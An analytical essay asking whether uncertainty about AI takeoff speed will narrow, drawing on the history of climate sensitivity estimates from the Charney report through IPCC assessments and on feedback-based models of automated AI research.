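# Will uncertainty about AI takeoff speed narrow? Lessons from the history of climate sensitivity

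## The two quantities and what narrowing means

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in Earth's average surface temperature after the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. Svante Arrhenius first calculated it in 1896. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C. In 2013, after decades of satellite records, ice cores and better computer models, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, still gave 1.5 to 4.5°C as its likely range. "Likely" here means a chance of at least 66% that the true value lies inside the range. In 2020 an assessment that combined all the major lines of evidence arrived at a range about half as wide, which the IPCC approximately adopted a year later. Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity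 be narrowed further?*, tell this history and ask what could narrow the range again.

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability rises once AI systems do most or all of the research that produces new AI systems. Some researchers expect that rise to take months, others expect decades, and others doubt that progress would accelerate at all. Estimates of climate sensitivity took a long time to narrow, and that history may help in judging how long the uncertainty about takeoff speed will last.

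No published work appears to compare the two cases at length. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) comes closest. It proposes that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, learn from the IPCC how to build consensus on AI policy. That lesson is about institutions, and the paper does not discuss how to estimate numbers. The comparison therefore seems to have had no critics yet, and much of it depends on definitions.

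### Climate sensitivity

Earth takes in energy as sunlight and gives it off as heat radiation. Extra carbon dioxide holds back some of the outgoing radiation, so more energy arrives than leaves. Climate scientists call a change in the energy balance caused by an outside factor radiative forcing, and they measure it in watts per square metre. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues in the IPCC's 2021 report, estimates the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide at 3.93 ± 0.47 watts per square metre. The surplus energy warms the surface, and a warmer surface gives off more radiation, so the warming continues until the surplus is gone. Climate sensitivity is the amount of warming needed to remove the surplus caused by doubled carbon dioxide. If each degree of warming sends another 1.3 watts per square metre back to space,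 the surplus is gone after about 3°C, which matches the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity.

The forcing is easier to estimate than the 1.3. *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'* (Hausfather, 2018) explains that if nothing about the planet changed except its temperature, doubled carbon dioxide would warm it by a little more than 1°C. But warmer air also holds more water vapour, a powerful greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice leave a darker surface that absorbs more sunlight. Clouds change too. More low cloud would reflect sunlight away, which would partly cancel the extra heat trapped by high clouds if they rose further. These responses are feedbacks, and the feedback factor, f, is the fraction of the total warming that comes from them. At a sensitivity of 3°C, f is well over half. Water vapour contributes most to the warming, according to Forster and colleagues, but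 clouds are the largest source of uncertainty.

Climate sensitivity is the warming after the oceans have finished adjusting. Heat takes decades to spread into the deep ocean, so scientists can't measure climate sensitivity directly and have to infer it from models, recent warming and evidence of ancient climates. It also doesn't measure how fast the planet warms. For that, scientists use the transient climate response, which is the warming at the moment of doubling if carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. Its best estimate is 1.8°C.

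### Takeoff speed and what lies behind it

Takeoff speed is meaningful only once the start and end of the takeoff are defined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it in 2014 as the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives his bands as decades to centuries for a slow takeoff, months to years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Others divide takeoff into stages. The milestones in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario from April 2025, include an AI that does the best human researcher's job faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies (July 2027), an AI vastly better than any human at AI research (November 2027), and an AI much better than any human at every cognitive task (April 2028). Counted from July 2027, takeoff lasts four months if it ends at the second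 of these milestones and nine if it ends at the third. An earlier starting milestone would lengthen both. The forecast's range for the April 2028 milestone runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

Much of the argument about fast takeoff concerns a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, while the stock of computing hardware stays the same. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe two opposing effects. Better software lets the same computers run more or better AI researchers, which improve the software further, but each new gain takes more work because the easy ideas are found first. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved system to work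 on research almost immediately, whereas manufacturing and construction delay better hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds to the definition that the number of human researchers also stays the same.

In the simplest model, the outcome of this contest depends on the returns to research effort, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input, meaning all the research ever done in the field, doubles. Suppose a laboratory's researchers are all copies of one AI, it buys no more computers, and the copies take a year to double the cumulative research. If r is 1, efficiency doubles once and the laboratory can run twice as many copies. The next doubling requires twice as much research, so it also takes a year. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice and the laboratory can run four times as many copies, so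 the next doubling takes only half a year.

| r | AI copies after the first doubling of research | Time for the second doubling | Time for the third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | 17 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 2 times as many | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 times as many | 6 months | 3 months |

According to Chan and colleagues, progress fades when r is below 1, keeps its pace when r is exactly 1, and accelerates while r is above 1. Physical limits on computation prevent r from staying above 1 forever. Small differences around 1 matter a great deal because they determine whether progress fades or accelerates, and the error bars on several published estimates include 1.

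The table assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. Economists relax this by writing r as λ/β, where λ is the return to more simultaneous effort (below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work) and β is how fast new ideas get harder to find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses this ratio and warns that it is hard to estimate well for frontier AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but they are different quantities.

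Another difficulty is that "efficiency" can mean two things. Better software can reduce the compute needed to run an existing AI, which allows more copies, or the compute needed to train an AI to a given level of ability, which allows the same computers to produce more capable systems. Only running efficiency directly enlarges the workforce. But Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, and nobody knows how similar the returns to the two are.

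The comparison should also include how much capability a given amount of computing power, or compute, produces. Developers have increased compute and improved software at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* examines how an AI's time horizon (the length of task it can complete, measured by the time a human would need) grows with training compute. But the data included Qwen2 72B, which used roughly as much training compute as the older GPT-3.5 and handled much longer tasks. The fivefold gain in the title therefore comes from ten times the compute together with an unknown amount of better software. Chan and colleagues warn that if past software gains depended on growing compute, estimates of r from that period are too high for a laboratory whose compute has stopped growing.

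AI capability also has no natural unit, whereas climate scientists can measure warming in degrees Celsius. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many tests into one scale but concede that a single number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do.

### Emissions and investment

Climate sensitivity is how much warming would follow if carbon dioxide doubled, so it doesn't depend on how much people actually emit. But the temperature in 2100 depends on emissions at least as much as on the precise value of the sensitivity, as Hausfather notes.

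Takeoff speed depends on how many chips companies buy and how much of their compute they give to research, whereas climate sensitivity is defined separately from how much people emit. The research group Epoch AI represents this dependence in GATE, an economic model in which investment pays for compute, compute produces more capable AI, and the resulting automation feeds back into the economy. Epoch AI calls GATE an integrated assessment model, the term climate economists use for models that combine the economy and the climate.

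This limits the comparison, because takeoff speed is more like the temperature in some future year than like climate sensitivity. The closer counterpart of climate sensitivity is r, which also describes the response to a doubling with other things held constant. Even if we knew r exactly, takeoff speed would still be uncertain. A forecaster's range for takeoff speed could also narrow because a financing boom or a new law had determined how much compute companies would have, even if nobody had learned anything about the returns to research.

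### How evidence narrows a range

The 2020 climate assessment relied on Bayesian reasoning, a method for revising beliefs as evidence comes in. It starts with a prior, how probable each possible value was judged to be before the new evidence. The likelihood is how probable that evidence would be if a given value were true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each value, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the revised probabilities.

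In a hypothetical case, someone considers climate sensitivities of 3°C and 6°C equally probable and rules out all other values. They then see a record of an ancient climate that would be four times as probable if the sensitivity were 3°C as it would be if the sensitivity were 6°C. Their odds for 3°C go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. A second record of the same strength raises the odds to 16:1, or about 94%, provided that its errors are unrelated to those of the first. A colleague who started with odds of 1:4 for 3°C would end at 4:1 after seeing both records. The evidence brings their estimates much closer, but if it had been weaker, their answers would have depended mostly on their starting points.

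Climate scientists still disagree about which prior to use. Sherwood and Forest report that switching between two priors, each with its advocates, moved the upper or lower limit of the 2020 range as much as removing an entire line of evidence. They trace part of the disagreement to the meaning of probability. Some scientists think of it as what a person would bet serious money on, while others think of it as a calculation from stated assumptions, as neutral as possible. Sherwood and Forest prefer the first definition because people have to make decisions with the result. Forecasters of AI takeoff rely on priors even more. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), whose makers also wrote AI 2027, states that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

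Calculating a likelihood also requires a model of what one would observe if a given value were true. Structural uncertainty is the uncertainty about whether that model has the right form. An estimate's error bars usually leave it out because they reflect only the scatter of the data within one model. Sherwood and Forest describe climate studies that used different models on essentially the same evidence and obtained ranges that barely overlapped. They propose averaging over all the models that nobody can rule out, and perhaps widening the result further in case the models share a fault.

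Ord gives an example from AI. In the usual equation, the rate of progress is proportional to capability raised to some power, and if that power exceeds 1, capability reaches infinity in finite time. Ord replaces the power with capability multiplied by its own logarithm. Capability then still outgrows every exponential, but it never reaches infinity. The two equations can look much alike over a short stretch of data. If someone fits the usual equation and reports an interval for the power, even a careful one, that interval doesn't account for the chance that the other equation is right.

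### Three meanings of narrowing

In the simplest sense, a range narrows when its published limits move closer together. This is easy to observe but is not a reliable measure of progress. The Charney committee had two early climate models to work from in 1979, and the climate scientist Andrew Dessler told Hausfather that its estimate of uncertainty was "way, way too small" for what it knew. If Dessler is right, researchers spent the following decades gathering the evidence needed to justify the committee's range, and the constant range concealed real progress. Published limits may also move closer together without enough justification. Sherwood and Forest were not persuaded by studies that claimed to have narrowed the range since 2020, because every one that quantified probabilities had neglected structural uncertainty.

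Narrowing can also mean that experts come to agree. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where participants with strong views on automated AI research fell into two groups. One group expected rapid progress to very advanced systems, and the other expected slower progress that levels off. Each could fit the same evidence to its own view. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those expecting slow progress could see a sign of limited intelligence, while those expecting fast progress could see a fault in the software tools that would soon disappear. The observation was about as likely on either view, so it gave neither group much reason to change its mind. Participants still wanted better data, but Toner and colleagues doubt that data alone will resolve the dispute.

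Surveys can make uncertainty seem narrower than it is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites polls in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% probability to explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and in which answers about an intelligence explosion have stayed fairly stable over time. But a median can stay stable however much researchers disagree. Agreement alone wouldn't prove much either, since the IPCC was still repeating the Charney range long after 1979, and Dessler objects that the range's original width had too little support.

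A decision-maker needs a range that is both tighter and correct. Nobody can look up the true climate sensitivity, so the practical way to check a range is to see whether separate kinds of evidence, any of which might have contradicted it, support it. Forster and colleagues found a high level of agreement among studies of physical processes, the temperature record and ancient climates. There are no ancient takeoffs to study, and the only direct test of an estimate of takeoff speed is the takeoff itself, when the estimate is no longer much use. The prospects for checking r are better, because a laboratory can vary its research effort and compute now, before AI has taken over the research, and measure the effect on efficiency.

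## Official ranges and expert judgments of climate sensitivity, 1979 to 2013

### How the Charney committee reached its range

In July 1979 nine scientists met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, because the White House's science office had asked the National Academy of Sciences how far to trust existing predictions of warming from carbon dioxide. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979), relied mainly on five simulations from two climate models. One model came from Syukuro Manabe's group at a US government laboratory in Princeton and the other from James Hansen's group at NASA. Only one of the five had appeared in print. Neither model included ocean currents, and two of Manabe's three simulations covered only a slice of one hemisphere with simplified geography. Those two gave about 3°C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide, and Manabe's global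 simulation gave about 2°C. Hansen's two gave 3.5 and 3.9°C.

The committee then examined why the results differed. In Hansen's model, tropical clouds carried moisture too high, which probably exaggerated the warming, while in Manabe's they didn't carry it high enough. Snow and ice reached too far towards the equator in one of Hansen's simulations and not far enough in two of Manabe's, which also made Hansen's results higher and Manabe's lower. The committee therefore treated Manabe's results as a lower bound, using 2°C, and Hansen's as an upper bound, using 3.5°C. It left out Hansen's 3.9°C result because it considered that simulation the less realistic of his two.

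The committee then widened the range to allow for what both models might have missed. It had searched for feedbacks strong enough to cancel much of the warming and found none, so it took only half a degree off the lower bound. It added a full degree to the upper bound because nobody knew what high clouds would do. The final range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a most probable value near 3°C. Charney and colleagues called the bounds they had taken from the models "at best informed guesses".

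The committee compared this range with a simpler calculation. Doubled carbon dioxide holds back about 4 watts per square metre, and the committee estimated that each degree of warming sends another 1.7 watts back to space, give or take 0.8. Dividing 4 by 1.7 gives 2.4°C, and the two limits give 1.6 and 4.5°C. This match supports the range less than it appears to, because the division left out an error of up to 25% in the 4 watts that the committee allowed for elsewhere in the report. If both errors were at their limits and pushed the result in the same direction, the range would be 1.2 to 5.6°C. Uncertainty about clouds also affected both calculations, and the committee described cloud modelling as one of the weakest parts of the work.

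Sherwood and Forest call the committee's effort to ask what the models neglected an admirable precedent, while Dessler complains that its range was far too narrow. Both can be right, because the committee identified the right problems but could only guess how large they were.

### The IPCC's first five reports

In 1982 a second National Academies panel re-examined the Charney committee's questions in light of newer research and saw no need to substantially revise the committee's answers. The IPCC, founded in 1988, started from the same range.

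| Report | Range (°C) | Best estimate (°C) | Stated chance that the true value is inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney committee, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 | 3 | Unclear ("probable error") |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 | None |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 | None |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5 | None | 66–90% |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5 | 3 | More than 66% |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 | None | At least 66% |

The last column changed more than the range did. Charney and colleagues gave their estimate as 3°C with a "probable error" of 1.5°C. In statistics, the range within one probable error of an estimate has a 50% chance of containing the true value. If they meant that, and the errors followed a bell curve, their 66% range would have been about 0.9 to 5.1°C. But in another chapter they wrote that they believed the warming "will be" between 1.5 and 4.5°C, which sounds much more confident than 50%. By 2001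 the IPCC was calling the same range "likely", a term with a formal probability attached, which made the claim more precise and, if Charney's group had meant 50%, more confident.

In 2007 the IPCC raised the lower limit of the range to 2°C and judged values below 1.5°C very unlikely. *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty* omits this change when it describes the range as having stalled for over 35 years. The IPCC moved the limit back in 2013, which Hausfather attributes partly to studies of recorded warming. Those studies often gave values below 2°C, whereas models and studies of ancient climates rarely did. The 2013 report also gave no best estimate because, as a footnote in its summary explained, the different lines of evidence didn't agree on a value. Pearce (2013) discussed the omission on the day the IPCC released the summary.

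The IPCC's rules made such disagreements hard to resolve. It reviews published research every six or seven years but may not do new research, and Sherwood and Forest explain that this limited its use of statistics to combine results. Combining several kinds of evidence by Bayesian reasoning would itself have been a research project. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) instead displayed many published probability distributions side by side and warned readers not to interpret some of them strictly as probabilities.

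Comparing studies without combining them can make the uncertainty look larger than it is. If two studies with independent, normally distributed errors each estimate 3 ± 1.5°C, their combined estimate is 3 ± 1.1°C, but a reviewer who only compares them sees two studies that agree on ± 1.5°C. When studies disagree, as they did in 2013, a reviewer who can't weigh them statistically has good reason to choose a range wide enough to cover most of them. So part of the width of the IPCC's range came from how it assessed the evidence, and more evidence of the same kind wouldn't necessarily have narrowed it.

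### Interviews with individual experts

A committee's range doesn't show what each member would have answered alone. To get individual answers, M. Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading US climate scientists for *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995) and asked each for probabilities, a method called expert elicitation. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), which Morgan and Keith helped write, describes the method.

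Researchers usually spend months testing the questions and then visit experts in their offices. They ask for the highest and lowest possible values first, because people who begin with a best estimate tend to stay too close to it. The interviewer then proposes a value slightly beyond each limit and asks whether the expert can explain how it might come about. An expert who finds an explanation may widen the range. The interviewer and the expert then fill in the probabilities between the limits. The researchers publish the experts' names but not who gave which answer, so that fear of colleagues' reactions doesn't discourage extreme estimates.

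All but one of the 16 experts largely agreed about climate sensitivity. They disagreed much more about how doubled carbon dioxide would change the temperature difference between the poles and the equator. The two quantities are closely related, but scientists had discussed the first far more widely. The experts may have learned something about sensitivity from that discussion, or they may have learned which answer was normal, and the interviews can't show which. The agreement also doesn't show that the one dissenter was wrong. The Climate Change Science Program's guide warns that an outlying expert may be right and everyone else mistaken, and it often advises against averaging the judgments of experts who disagree.

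Kirsten Zickfeld, Morgan, David Frame and Keith published a second set of interviews in 2010, with 14 leading climate scientists. They asked about three possible paths for radiative forcing. All 14 experts named clouds as the largest source of uncertainty about future temperatures. Even for a moderate rise in forcing, their median estimates of warming between 2000 and 2050 ran from 0.8 to 1.8°C, and some pairs of experts gave 25th to 75th percentile ranges that didn't overlap.

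Ten of the 14 experts also put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C at more than 17%. Zickfeld and her colleagues chose 17% as the threshold because a 66% range leaves 34% outside it, or 17% at each end if the split is even. The IPCC had never said the split was even, and in 2007 it had noted that it couldn't exclude values well above 4.5°C, so the ten experts didn't strictly contradict it. But anyone who assumed an even split would have underestimated the probability that most of these experts gave to values above 4.5°C.

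The contrast was clearer for aerosols, the small airborne particles that mostly cool the climate. When Morgan, Peter Adams and Keith interviewed 24 specialists about aerosol forcing, 13 gave 90% intervals with lower limits clearly below that of the IPCC's own 90% interval from 2007. Morgan concludes in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections* that IPCC panels may often produce tighter ranges than their members would give individually. Individual ranges may also be too narrow. Morgan cites 21 studies, covering more than 10,000 questions, in which the truth fell outside people's extreme limits more often than it should have.

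### Did the range survive because so many people used it?

In *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998), Jeroen van der Sluijs and three co-authors proposed a social explanation for why the official range had stayed the same for two decades while knowledge of the climate changed dramatically. In their account, scientists kept the numbers but changed the reasons for them and the meaning attached to them. The constant range was useful because it connected groups with different needs. Climate modellers could treat it as a summary of their results, and policy specialists could use it as a fixed point for planning, without agreeing on exactly what it meant. Lahn, in *Boundary Objects*, presents their study as an analysis of an especially stable "boundary object", something that several communities share but understand differently.

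Psychologists use "anchoring" for the pull of a first number on later estimates, which is why interviewers ask experts for the limits of their range first. Van der Sluijs and his co-authors meant a collective process that could operate even if every individual scientist were immune to that pull, because scientists need a strong argument to replace a number that many people rely on but can repeat it without one.

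The IPCC's 1990 report fits this account well. The models it reviewed gave sensitivities from 1.9 to 5.2°C, compared with the 2 to 3.5°C from which the Charney committee had started. Adding the committee's margins to the new results would have produced 1.4 to 6.2°C, though the comparison is rough because the committee had also left out its highest simulation. The IPCC decided that the model results didn't justify changing the accepted range, and it lowered the best estimate to 2.5°C, partly because observed warming suggested a low value. The range had begun as model results plus a margin for error, but its top was now below the highest model result. In 1995 the IPCC again found no strong reason for a change. In both years it asked whether the evidence was strong enough to displace the old range, rather than working out a new one from scratch.

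The rival explanation is that the range was about right and the evidence never warranted a different one. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate: Perspectives on a Scientific Assessment*, a review of the Charney report written three decades later, found many of its conclusions still valid. The narrower ranges of 2020 and 2021 lie entirely within 1.5 to 4.5°C. The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* adds that carbon dioxide rose by about 21% in the 40 years after the committee met, while the surface warmed by about 0.66°C. That is consistent with about 2.5°C of warming per doubling, but the calculation is weak support because it leaves out other greenhouse gases, the cooling effect of aerosols and the ocean's delay in warming.

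The changes of 2007 and 2013 count against a strong version of the anchoring argument, in which the range could not move. The IPCC raised the lower limit in 2007, then lowered it again in 2013 in response to new studies. That second change may have been a mistake, because later research found reasons why estimates from recorded warming come out too low, but it was still a response to evidence. Estimates from recorded warming also disagreed with the other evidence, so a careful reviewer in 2013 could have arrived at a wide range without having heard of the Charney report.

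The evidence does not as easily explain why the endpoints were so often exactly 1.5 and 4.5°C. The IPCC gave its limits to the nearest half degree, so rounding could hide modest shifts in the evidence. The habit of keeping the old range unless someone made a strong case against it would have preserved both limits through larger shifts too, as it seems to have done in 1990. The evidence therefore accounts for much of the range's width, but convention probably helped to fix the limits. Nobody can test this directly, because no separate panel assessed the same evidence without knowing the Charney range.

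The agreed numbers also influenced people outside the research community. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that policymakers anchor on the expected outcomes in IPCC reports, and that governments now needed to understand the extreme possibilities that a consensus can leave out. Van der Sluijs (2010) complained more broadly that the search for consensus gives too little exposure to scientific and political dissent.

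When a published range has stayed the same for years, a reader can check what probability was assigned to it at each date, and whether anyone has recalculated it from the evidence without starting from the old limits. Morgan recommends that the IPCC question its authors separately before they begin to work together, which would show whether their joint range is narrower than their individual ones. Surveys of AI researchers already question people separately, but respondents may still agree only because they have read the same few forecasts.

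A range's past stability is also a poor guide to how long it will last. Morgan and Keith concluded in 1995 that research was unlikely to reduce the uncertainty about climate change dramatically within a few decades, and for climate sensitivity they were right for about 25 years. Most of the experts interviewed in 2010 expected their own uncertainty to shrink only modestly over the next 20 years, but the official range halved within 11 years.

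## How feedback magnifies small errors

The habits of committees are one explanation for the wide range of climate sensitivity estimates, and Roe and Baker (2007) proposed a mathematical one. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* argued that strong feedbacks turn small errors in estimates of individual climate processes into large errors in estimates of total warming, so research on clouds or water vapour would narrow the range only slowly. Models of automated AI research have a similar mathematical form.

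### From the feedback factor to warming

Without feedbacks, doubled carbon dioxide would warm Earth by about 1.2°C. Feedbacks contribute a fraction f of the total warming, so the total is the original 1.2°C plus f times the total:

warming = 1.2°C + f × warming

Solving for the warming gives:

warming = 1.2°C / (1 − f)

| Feedback factor (f) | Warming | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
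| 0.5 | 2.4°C | |
| 0.6 | 3.0°C | 0.6°C |
| 0.7 | 4.0°C | 1.0°C |
| 0.8 | 6.0°C | 2.0°C |

Each equal increase in f adds more warming than the last, and the warming grows without limit as f approaches 1. A small error in f produces an error in warming about 1.2/(1 − f)² times as large. An error of 0.01 in f therefore changes the warming by about 0.05°C when f is 0.5 and 0.3°C when f is 0.8.

Roe and Baker took their values of f from two published comparisons of climate models. In one, water vapour and a related change in how temperature falls with height contributed 0.31, clouds 0.22, and snow and ice 0.09. The total was 0.62 ± 0.13, where 0.13 is the standard deviation (about two thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre). The other comparison gave 0.70 ± 0.14. Because the feedback factors are added together, an error of 0.1 in a small feedback matters as much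 as the same error in a large one. The error for clouds was three times that for water vapour.

### The long upper tail

Roe and Baker assumed that the errors in f follow a bell curve. The formula stretches the upper half of that curve and compresses the lower half. *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?* (Roe and Armour, 2011) used 0.65 ± 0.13 for f and obtained a median sensitivity of 3.4°C, with a 5% chance of less than 2.1°C and a 5% chance of more than 8.6°C. The upper figure is four times as far from the median as the lower one.

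The next table applies the same formula to larger and smaller errors. It keeps the average f at 0.65 and leaves out values of 1 or more, which would mean runaway warming.

| Error in f | 90% range of climate sensitivity | Chance of 4.5–8°C | Chance of more than 8°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 0.20 | 1.8–15.1°C | 19% | 12% |
| ± 0.13 | 2.1–8.6°C | 20% | 6% |
| ± 0.10 | 2.3–6.5°C | 18% | 2% |
| ± 0.065 | 2.6–4.9°C | 10% | 0.1% |

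Roe and Baker focused on the chance that climate sensitivity is between 4.5 and 8°C, just above the IPCC's range at the time. Halving the error in f from 0.20 to 0.10 hardly changes that chance, because about as much probability moves into the band from above 8°C as moves out of it towards the middle of the distribution. Roe and Baker concluded that foreseeable research on physical processes would not greatly reduce the uncertainty. They correctly predicted that the IPCC's next range, published in 2013, would be much like the one from 2007.

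### Objections to Roe and Baker

In *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) accepted the formula but rejected the conclusion. Roe and Baker had measured uncertainty about f by its standard deviation, but uncertainty about warming by the chance that it falls in a fixed band. For any bell-shaped quantity, the chance of falling in a band just above the centre rises, flattens out and then falls as the spread grows, so the flat stretch has nothing to do with climate. With ordinary measures of spread, uncertainty about warming shrinks roughly in proportion to the error in f, and often faster. In the table, halving the error from 0.13 to 0.065 cuts the width of the 90% range by almost two thirds. Hannart and colleagues also thought that the models of the time already put the error near 0.09, where even the chance of 4.5 to 8°C of warming starts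 to drop quickly as the error shrinks.

Roe and Armour granted that the range narrows by any measure, but replied that the chance of exceeding 4.5°C stays high. In the table, that chance falls from 31% to 20% as the error halves from 0.20 to 0.10. So Hannart and colleagues were right about the width of the range, but Roe and Baker had identified a real difficulty for anyone mainly worried about extreme warming.

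The bell curve is an assumption, and Roe and Baker acknowledged that the far end of the tail comes from it. They found that the chance of values just above the IPCC's range was similarly hard to reduce when they used a curve without an extreme tail. Roe and Armour added that a sum of many separate feedbacks should be close to a bell curve. That argument works best if the feedbacks vary independently, and in climate models they don't. Huybers (2010), in *Compensation between Model Feedbacks and Curtailment of Climate Sensitivity*, found in 12 model runs that stronger cloud feedback tended to go with weaker feedback from ice and water vapour. The runs gave a 95% interval for climate sensitivity of 2.1 to 5.5°C, and removing this compensation between feedbacks widened it to 1.9 to 8.0°C. If the real climate has the same compensation, the tail is shorter than a sum of independent errors would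 suggest.

The choice of prior matters too. Roe and Baker's calculation is equivalent to a Bayesian one that starts by treating all values of f as equally probable. Other studies had started by treating all values of climate sensitivity as equally probable, which seems equally neutral. But if the sensitivity must lie between 1.2 and 10°C, a uniform prior on sensitivity gives a 63% chance of more than 4.5°C before anyone looks at evidence, while a uniform prior on f gives 17%. *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (Curry, 2011) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which the climate scientists James Annan and Julia Hargreaves criticised the popular uniform prior on sensitivity. Many of the estimates they examined gave more than a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 6°C.

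Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another look at climate sensitivity*, attacked the formula itself. It treats the feedbacks as equally strong at every temperature, and they argued that this approximation fails just where the formula gives its most dramatic results, near f = 1. They added a term proportional to the square of the warming:

extra energy = (1 − f) × warming / 0.3 + a × warming²

The extra energy is about 4 watts per square metre for doubled carbon dioxide. If a is positive, the warming is no longer infinite when f reaches 1. With a = 0.06, for example, the warming at that point would be about 8°C.

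The dispute then became about the size of *a*. In *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, Roe and Baker (2011) collected 12 values from published modelling studies, which ranged from about −0.06 to 0.06. Negative values make the tail longer. Zaliapin and Ghil had illustrated their argument with values of 0.1, 1 and 10, and Roe and Baker replied that *a* would have to be almost ten times the model values to make much difference. Roe and Armour's calculations from later that year suggest that this reply was too strong. They found that *a* = 0.11, less than twice the largest model value, would eliminate the tail above about 8°C. Removing the asymmetry entirely would require a value near 1.2.

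Evidence about total warming avoids this problem because it doesn't require adding up the feedbacks. RealClimate's *The certainty of uncertainty* (2007), a commentary by climate scientists, cited earlier work by Annan and Hargreaves, who combined twentieth-century observations with evidence from the last ice age. They found a sensitivity close to 3°C and a high probability that it was below 4.5°C. The commentary also cautioned that the Eocene, an extremely warm period about 50 million years ago, was hotter than climate models could explain, and that modestly stronger feedbacks might account for the difference.

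A single estimate based on total warming can also have a long tail of high values. Roe and Armour divided the recorded warming by the net forcing behind it, which they put at 0.90 ± 0.55 watts per square metre. Because that forcing might have been close to zero, their 95th percentile for climate sensitivity was 12.1°C. Combining independent estimates helps more. Two such estimates of the feedback factor f, each 0.65 ± 0.13, would together reduce the chance that sensitivity exceeds 8°C from 6% to about 1.5%. Roe and Armour expected substantial progress on the tail only from combining estimates in this way, or from comparing models with observations in more detail than the global average allows.

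### The same arithmetic in AI research

Chan and colleagues model automated research with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. As before, λ is the return to more simultaneous effort and β is how fast new ideas get harder to find. After full automation, better software adds research labour, so Chan and colleagues make E proportional to A, although they call this questionable when the gains make systems more capable instead of cheaper to run. They also leave out limits on computing power. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives:

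dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(λ−β).

When software quality doubles, so does the research workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^λ. But ideas also become harder to find, so the same percentage improvement takes 2^β times as much output. The growth rate therefore changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ exceeds β, holds steady if they are equal, and slows down if β is larger.

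Chan and colleagues work through a case in which the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of published estimates for three areas of AI research. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

The same reasoning gives the time to a tenfold speed-up for other values of λ − β. Let q = 2^−(λ−β) be the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's. If the doublings went on forever, they would take 4.5 × (1 + q + q² + …) = 4.5/(1 − q) months in total. Once progress is ten times as fast, the remaining doublings take a tenth of that total, so the tenfold speed-up arrives after the first nine tenths, or 4.05/(1 − q) months.

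| λ − β | Each doubling relative to the last | Time to a tenfold speed-up | Total software improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 76% | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 0.2 | 87% | 31 months | 100,000-fold |
| 0.1 | 93% | 5 years | 10-billion-fold |
| 0 | 100% | Never | |
| −0.1 | 107% | Never | |

When λ − β is small, 1 − q is about 0.69 × (λ − β), and the time to a tenfold speed-up is about 5.8/(λ − β) months. Like 1.2°C/(1 − f), this formula divides a fixed number by the distance from a threshold, so an error matters more the closer the true value is to that threshold. Changing λ − β from 0.39 to 0.49 or 0.29 moves the tenfold speed-up to 14 or 22 months, respectively. Changing it from 0.15 to 0.25 or 0.05 moves the speed-up to about two years or about ten. The long tail is on the slow side here, whereas in climate it is on the side of greater warming.

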